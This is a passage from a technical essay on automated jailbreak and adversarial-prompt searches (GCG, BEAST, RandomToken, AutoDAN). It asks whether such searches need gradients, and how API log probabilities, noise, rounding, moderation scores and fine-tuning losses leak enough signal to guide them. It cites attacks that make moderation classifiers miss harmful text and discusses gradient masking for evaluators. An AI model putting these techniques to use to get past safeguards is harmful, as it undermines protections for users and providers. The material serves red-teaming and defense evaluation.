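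The noise could still change the order of similar candidates. Hayase and colleagues kept 128 at a time, and if these were evenly spread over a range of 3, neighbors would differ by only 0.024. The noise in the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.096, so even a true gap of 0.1 would appear reversed about 15% of the time. Such reversals matter little while the search is making large gains, but they matter more when progress slows, because the researchers found that the candidates could then be closer together. They took no measures against the noise, and about 90% of their solutions worked again when repeated.

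Stronger noise would disrupt an attack more, but an attacker can average it out. If a provider added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each token's log probability, the loss on an eight-token target would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. An attacker could reduce this to 0.28 by repeating each query 100 times and averaging the results. The same noise would change an honest user's reading of a single probability by a factor of 2.7 or more about a third of the time. If the provider added identical noise each time a prompt was repeated, neither attackers nor honest users could average it out.

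The effect of rounding depends on whether the provider rounds log probabilities or probabilities. Rounding the log probabilities in the earlier example to whole numbers gives −14 and −13, so the attacker can still see the improvement. Rounding the probabilities to four decimal places gives 0.0000 for both, which hides the improvement. Rounding probabilities therefore hides differences between very small probabilities, where sampling is also useless, but leaves a clear difference between 0.90 and 0.70.

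This protection weakens once the target's first token has a probability of a few percent, because rounded probabilities will then show further gains. Andriushchenko and colleagues often got their target word into the top 20 just by writing a good prompt, so an attacker may start from there. Natural noise can also let repeated queries reveal a difference that one rounded value hides. If a log probability varies with a standard deviation of 0.068 before the provider rounds it to a whole number, a true value of −13.45 will come back as −13 about three times in four, while a true value of −13.55 will do so about one time in four.

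Removing the scores avoids these problems only if no other feature exposes the same information. Google's fine-tuning service lets customers train a model on their own data. Labunets and colleagues found that attackers could use the losses it reported in place of log probabilities until Google restricted the service in April 2025.

Providers also return scores from other models. OpenAI's moderation service scores each text from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harmful content. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues used those scores and 2,000 requests to find a string that stopped the service from flagging 99.2% of 554 harmful texts that they hadn't used in the search. The attack fooled the moderation model but didn't make a chatbot write anything. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply alongside ordinary responses. These scores don't contain the target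 loss, but an attacker could use them to rank replies, much like scores from a judge model.

### What honest users lose

Many developers use log probabilities to tell how confident a model is. A company that sorts customer messages might accept a label with a probability of 0.98 but have a person check one with a probability of 0.55. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* asked whether OpenAI planned to bring log probabilities back and whether anyone had another way to score confidence.

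Turning reasoning off doesn't always make log probabilities available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted confidence scores for classification labels and used structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format. GPT-5.1 returned nine log probabilities for a short reply without structured outputs and an empty list with them, while the older GPT-4.1 returned log probabilities in both cases. GPT-5.2 had the same problem as GPT-5.1 in the developer's tests. The developer therefore had to choose between a reliable format and a confidence score for classification, one of the main uses of structured outputs.

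Sampling can substitute for log probabilities, but by the same calculation as before, telling a 90% label from a 70% one takes about 30 samples of each prompt instead of one query. That is far fewer than the 12 million samples an attacker would need to follow a one-in-a-million target, but it still multiplies what the company pays to sort each message. With a reasoning model, samples also capture the variation between chains of reasoning, which a single log probability would miss.

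Restricting logit bias also interferes with its legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues say these include keeping a model's output within certain limits and imitating fine-tuning. They suggest replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would support some of these uses. Labunets and colleagues describe a similar conflict in fine-tuning, where honest developers need detailed training losses and control over the settings to train a model well.

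Hiding log probabilities also makes it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. The signature test from Finlayson and colleagues can show that a provider has secretly changed or replaced a model, but it requires output scores. A customer who receives only text can compare the quality and style of replies over time, but a new hidden prompt can change both even when the model is the same.

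## Does prompt optimisation need gradients?

The claim that a prompt search needs gradients usually rests on three premises:

1. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all.
2. A score describes only the prompt that produced it, while one gradient estimates the effect of every single-token swap.
3. Those estimates are accurate enough to guide a search.

All three could be true without making gradients necessary, because something else might guide the search just as well. People also tend to confuse the claim that gradients are necessary, meaning that no search succeeds without them, with the weaker claim that they reduce the number of prompts a search has to test. A single success without gradients refutes the first claim, while the second is a matter of how many fewer prompts the search has to test.

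### Testing the premises

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts, too many to test them all. But a search can change one token at a time and measure its progress along the way, and at most 20 changes can turn any 20-token prompt into any other. It also only has to find a prompt that works, not the best one. Testing 100 random tokens at one position gives a 63% chance of trying at least one of the best 1%.

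A single gradient covers far more swaps than a single score. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Computing a gradient therefore takes about as much computation as testing three prompts, and it provides estimates for 640,000 swaps. But a search can combine scores from many tests. Once it has tested a few replacements at every position, the scores roughly indicate which positions matter. BEAST also ranks the whole vocabulary with a single forward pass.

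Whether the estimates are accurate enough depends on how the search uses them. In the measurements on real models, the gradient was a poor way to pick the single best swap but probably good enough for drawing up a shortlist.

The random searches by Andriushchenko and colleagues and by Rando and Vaiter show that prompt optimisation doesn't need gradients. The remaining question is how many extra tests a search needs without them. This matters most to safety teams, who have the weights and must decide how to spend their computing budget.

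### What optimization theory predicts

Mathematicians have studied this question for functions of continuous variables. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, consider convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false valleys. Their method measures the function f at a point x and again a tiny distance u away in a random direction z, and uses the difference to estimate the gradient:

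g ≈ [(f(x + uz) − f(x)) / u] z

Suppose the true gradient is (−1, 0.5). The direction (1, 1) has a slope of −0.5, so the estimate is (−0.5, −0.5). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of −1.5, so the estimate is (−1.5, 1.5). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, but their average equals it. The individual estimates are noisy. Their average squared length is 2.5, twice that of the true gradient, and with d variables the ratio would be d.

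The noise forces the method to take smaller steps. To get within ε of the minimum, a method that uses gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, while the two-point method needs on the order of d/ε². Duchi and colleagues also prove that no other method based on pairs of values can do much better in the worst case. For a prompt of 20 embeddings with 4,096 numbers each, d is 81,920.

The penalty is larger if the two measurements don't share the same random noise, and the number of measurements can then grow with d². An API whose log probabilities change from call to call resembles this case, although the penalty is small when the noise is small.

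Golovin, Karro and colleagues (2019), in *Gradientless Descent*, found a way around most of the cost for functions that depend on only a few directions. Their method doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It tries random steps of several lengths and moves to the best point it finds, or stays put if none is better. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of measurements it needs is:

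k Q log(n) log(R/ε)

Here n is the number of variables, k is the number of directions that affect the function, and Q describes how unevenly the function curves. R is the size of the space, and ε is how close the search must get to the best point. If 20 directions out of 81,920 affect the function, k log(n) is about 226.

The method works without information about which directions matter, because a random step moves along all directions at once and movement along the irrelevant ones doesn't change the value. If the other directions matter slightly, progress stays fast until the search gets close to the minimum. If all directions matter equally, the number of steps is again proportional to n.

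Gradientless Descent only checks whether one value is lower than another, so it works equally well with any rescaling that preserves their order. Prompt searches that keep the lowest-loss candidate have the same property, so they would make the same choices using the target's probability instead of its logarithm, provided the API reported enough digits.

### Why the theorems don't settle the question for prompts

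Neither theorem applies directly to tokens. Both assume that the search can take steps of any size, but a prompt search has to jump from one token to another. Both also assume a function with no local minima worse than the global minimum or, for Golovin and colleagues, an order-preserving rescaling of such a function. A prompt search can get stuck at a prompt that no single token swap improves, even though much better prompts exist.

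The gradient method in Duchi and colleagues' comparison also has no equivalent for tokens. It can follow the gradient without checking the result, whereas GCG has to test its candidates, 512 at a time in the standard settings. GCG therefore already does much of the computation that a search without gradients needs.

How much gradients help depends on the shape of the target loss. At one extreme, if the loss were exactly linear in the embeddings, one backward pass would give the exact effect of every swap and combination of swaps, so the attacker could write down the best prompt immediately. An attacker with only scores would have to work out 81,920 unknown slopes, which would take about that many tests even if they knew all the embeddings.

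If the loss were flat except when one particular token appeared at one particular position, the gradient would be zero at every other token, and both attackers would have to try tokens one by one. Real target losses lie somewhere between these cases, and only experiments can show where.

### Removing the gradient from GCG

Hayase and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They first changed how GCG chooses positions. The original spreads its tests over all positions, while their version tests one replacement at each position, then runs the remaining tests at the position where the loss fell most. Suppose the prompt "table green seven" has a loss of 6.2, and replacing each word in turn gives losses of 6.9, 6.1 and 5.9. The search would then test more replacements for *seven* and keep the other two words unchanged.

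One experiment compared the original GCG with an improved version by counting how many times each had to measure the target loss when trying to make Vicuna 7B write exact harmful strings. With gradients, the improved version needed about half as many measurements to reach the same success rate. When it drew token replacements at random instead of using gradients, it still outperformed the original by about 30%.

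Hayase and colleagues don't specify whether the 30% refers to measurements or successes. If it refers to measurements, and the original GCG needs 100, the results are:

| Position rule | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | Not reported |
| Improved | About 50 | About 70–77 |

The search that beat GCG without gradients also used a different position rule, so its result doesn't show that gradients are worthless. The two improved searches differ only in whether they use the gradient, and removing it raised the number of measurements by about 40–54%. If the 30% refers to successes instead, the published figures don't give the gradient's contribution.

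On the first reading, gradients reduced the number of measurements by roughly a third. That is useful, but far less than the factor of 81,920 in the linear case. It is also less than the saving from the better position rule, which needs only scores. The experiment covers one model from 2023, so the saving could be quite different on other models.

An attacker can save a similar amount by rejecting bad prompts early. Hayase and colleagues did this when attacking GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They scored the target one token at a time and stopped once the running loss was too high for the prompt to be worth keeping, which cut the cost of the attack by about 30%. This wouldn't help someone who runs the model and can score the whole target in one forward pass.

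Other searches without gradients did much worse on the same task. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN to make Vicuna 7B produce exact strings, and it succeeded on 1 of 574 in one mode and none in the other. AutoDAN had about 70 tokens, while their own attack had only 20 and succeeded 79.1% of the time using Vicuna 7B's gradients.

AutoDAN's default settings gave it only about a quarter as many queries, but that can't explain such a large gap. The lack of gradients probably doesn't explain it either, because random token replacement did well without them. AutoDAN's rewording and near-synonyms are probably a poor way to make a model write one exact string. Comparing a gradient attack with a gradient-free one is therefore weak evidence about gradients unless both test similar changes to the prompt.

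Searches without gradients can also be quick when the task is easier. Hayase and colleagues searched, without gradients or a surrogate model, for tokens that would stop Llama Guard 7B, Meta's moderation model, from flagging harmful texts. After 320 queries per text, the search succeeded on 59% of texts with five added tokens and 87% with 20. Some of those texts may have gone unflagged without an attack, since OpenAI's moderation service failed to flag 34% of the same collection before any tokens were added.

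### Guessing at random with the same budget

Howe and colleagues compared GCG and BEAST with RandomToken, a much simpler baseline attack. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not, and then added tokens to make the models give wrong answers. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and, if the model still answers correctly, discards all ten and draws new ones.

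RandomToken ran for 1,280 steps and GCG for only two or ten, which looks very uneven. But each GCG step tests 128 texts, so the budgets are closer than they seem:

| Attack | Steps | Texts tested per step | Total tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, three of the tasks | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| GCG, the other three tasks | 2 | 128 | 256 |
| RandomToken | 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 |
| BEAST | 25 | 49 | About 1,225 |

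Ten gradients add the equivalent of about 30 forward passes, or 2%, to GCG's total. GCG and RandomToken therefore used nearly equal computation on three tasks, but RandomToken tested five times as many texts on the other three.

Howe and colleagues describe RandomToken as similar to GCG but without the gradient-guided search. RandomToken also never measures the loss, and it starts again after every failure, so it can't build on a partial success. If GCG beats it, any of these differences could be the reason. A fair test of the gradient would keep GCG's loss measurements and replace only its gradient-based shortlist with random tokens, as Hayase and colleagues did.

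In another experiment, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist RandomToken and then attacked them with GCG. The training protected small models more than large ones. The researchers suspect that small models learn to ignore unexpected endings in general, while large models need practice against more sophisticated attacks. The result suggests that GCG finds weaknesses in large models that random guessing misses, but again it doesn't show whether the gradient or the loss is responsible.

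Their results also help translate a saving in computation into a success rate. For each model and attack, they fitted a line relating the success rate p to the computation C:

p / (1 − p) = b Cᵃ

The constants a and b vary between models and attacks. Suppose that a is 1 and that a search without gradients needs 1.5 times as many tests to reach the same success rate. When the search with gradients succeeds on 50% of its targets, the search without them succeeds on 40% for the same computation. This difference is noticeable for an attacker with a fixed budget, but it can be smaller than the effect of a good starting prompt.

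### GCG against beam search

Cardoso and colleagues ran a larger comparison of searches with and without gradients, which tried to activate 486 features inside Gemma 2 2B. GCG, which uses gradients, beat the gradient-free BEAST on 56.4% of the features. That lead is small, though with 486 features it is a little too large to put down to chance.

GCG did better on features in the early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. One possible reason is that fewer layers separate an early feature from the input, which could make its response more linear and the gradient more reliable. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the late layers are a better guide to the target loss, which depends on the final layer's output.

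The two methods also used their time differently. GCG improved six prompts in parallel and tested 32 candidates per iteration. BEAST kept 128 prompts and tried 32 continuations of each, or about 41,000 candidates over ten steps. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods on similar hardware. It doesn't measure how much a gradient helps when the number of tests is fixed.

ADAPT, a hybrid of GCG and BEAST, starts with a beam search and then switches at random between gradient-guided swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%. The two sources of candidates seem to complement each other, since GCG and BEAST often failed on different features. But ADAPT also keeps several groups of prompts separate so that they don't converge on the same solution, which may account for part of its lead.

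GCG's results depended heavily on chance and the starting prompt. In a separate experiment on 50 mostly difficult features, Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same prompt typically reached final activations that differed by 20% of the strongest activation in a large collection of text. Starting from a prompt written by the model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. Researchers who compare methods by running each one only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of gradients.

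### Gradients without a backward pass

Two papers from 2026 get gradients without running a backward pass during the search. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, GCG draws up its shortlist from a predicted gradient, which a linear formula computes from one of the model's intermediate layers. On two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the success rates were:

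| Model and test set | Random tokens, no search | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did at least as well as the exact one in all four cases, but the differences were within the margin of error. On the newer Qwen3-4B, both versions succeeded on about 5% of HarmBench requests and none of the JailbreakBench requests.

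This could be because the predictions are very accurate or because GCG doesn't need much accuracy. The same paper's results for attacks on embeddings support the second explanation. Those attacks change the embeddings directly and follow the gradient without testing alternatives. On Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one cut the success rate of a ten-step attack from 72.1% to 18.7%. The researchers trained separate predictors for the two kinds of attack, so the comparison isn't exact, but gradient errors seem to do far more harm when no forward pass checks the result.

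A more direct test would give GCG a random shortlist but still let it measure the loss. The paper doesn't include this test, and it notes that its random-token baseline is not a substitute, so it isn't clear how much even the exact gradient contributed.

The predicted gradient made the search 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Howe and colleagues estimate that a backward pass accounts for less than 1% of the computation in a step that tests 512 candidates, so these runs probably tested far fewer. They also took only about 5 to 10 seconds per request, whereas a standard 500-step run on Llama 2 7B takes more than an hour at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured. The low success rates on Qwen3-4B are therefore little evidence of how well it would resist a longer attack.

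Attackers still need the model's weights to use this method, because it learns the formula from exact gradients and reads the model's internal states during the search. The formula works only for the model, layer, objective and kind of prompt it was trained on. For one of the embedding attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting the formula took 159 to 260 seconds, so the method saved time overall only after between 1,280 and 2,113 attacks.

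*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) avoids backward passes through the model, but only for toy models. Baker, Pathak and colleagues trained small transformers with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, on sequences from simple random processes, such as flips of a coin with a different bias each time. A model trained this way infers from the prompt which process probably generated it, and continues the sequence accordingly.

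The method first has the model write 5,000 long sequences with no prompt. The share of ones in each sequence gives one bias that is plausible under the model. The method then looks for a prompt that would make the model infer a bias likely to produce the wanted output. This search uses a gradient computed in terms of the biases, not the transformer's weights, and doesn't run the model again after the initial sampling.

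The new method had mixed results against GCG. In one set of tests, the models had been trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it, and the goal was to find a six-token prompt that matched a chosen pattern of outputs. The new method usually found one of the best three of the 64 possible prompts, while GCG's average rank was between 5 and 16. In another test, the goal was a balanced sequence of brackets, with 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. With 50-token prompts, GCG's output was balanced 61% of the time, compared with about 2% for the new method.

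The initial samples take 10 million forward passes, although the same samples can serve any number of goals. Testing all 64 six-token prompts would take only 1,024 forward passes. The method is a useful example of a search that finds its gradient from sampled text alone. However, it depends on knowing what kind of process the model has learned to infer, which nobody can write down for a large chatbot.

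### When a defense hides the gradient

If gradients only reduce the number of tests a search needs, a search that uses them should usually do at least as well as one that doesn't. When the gradient-based search does worse, one possible reason is gradient masking, where a defense makes the gradient useless without making the model more robust.

Rounding can make the gradient zero even when swapping a token would lower the loss. Suppose a defense rounds one of a model's internal values to the nearest whole number, and the loss equals the result. The current token gives 2.2, which rounds to 2, and another token gives 0.1, which rounds to 0, so replacing the first with the second lowers the loss by 2. But the gradient is zero, because very small changes to 2.2 don't change the rounded value.

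In this situation, every token at a position has the same gradient entry. If the software breaks ties in a fixed order, GCG chooses from the same 256 tokens at every step, which is less than 1% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. A search that draws from the whole vocabulary and measures the loss could still find the swap.

A masked gradient can also be large and wrong. Suppose a defense adds a small, rapid ripple to a loss that would otherwise equal x:

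L = x + 0.1 sin(100x)

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.1, so a swap that lowers x by 1 still lowers the loss by at least 0.8. But the slope is now 1 + 10 cos(100x), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at nearly half of all values of x.

Developers can cause gradient masking without meaning to. If they train a model against a gradient attack, training favors any change that makes the attack fail, whether or not the change removes the weakness that the attack exploited.

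Evaluators should worry when a score-only search beats a gradient search. Anyone with the weights can also see the scores and ignore the gradient, so the best white-box attack can't be weaker than the best score-only attack with the same budget. If the gradient search does worse, it wasn't the best white-box attack, and its success rate understates how vulnerable the model is.

A gradient attack can do poorly for reasons other than masking. The original GCG lost to a search without gradients on Vicuna 7B because it had a worse rule for choosing positions. A gradient can also suit one attack and not another. On JailbreakBench, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested two one-step attacks on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B. FGM, which steps along the gradient itself, succeeded on 8% of requests with the exact gradient and 22% with the predicted one. FGSM, which uses only the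 sign of each gradient entry, succeeded on 22% with the exact gradient and 4% with the predicted one. An evaluator who had tried only FGM with exact gradients would have concluded that the model was much safer than it was.

To tell masking from a badly tuned search, an evaluator can run the same attack twice, once with the gradient's shortlist and once with a random one, and keep everything else the same. Doing this on the model before and after the defense gives three main possibilities:

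| Does the gradient help on the original model? | Does it help on the defended model? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The gradient still works, so masking is unlikely to be the main problem |
| Yes | No | The defense is probably masking the gradient |
| No | No | The gradient is a poor guide for this loss, with or without the defense |

The test requires several runs of each search, because the variation between runs can be as large as the gradient's effect. Even when the gradient still works, the evaluator should report the highest success rate any method reached, since a real attacker can choose the best method.
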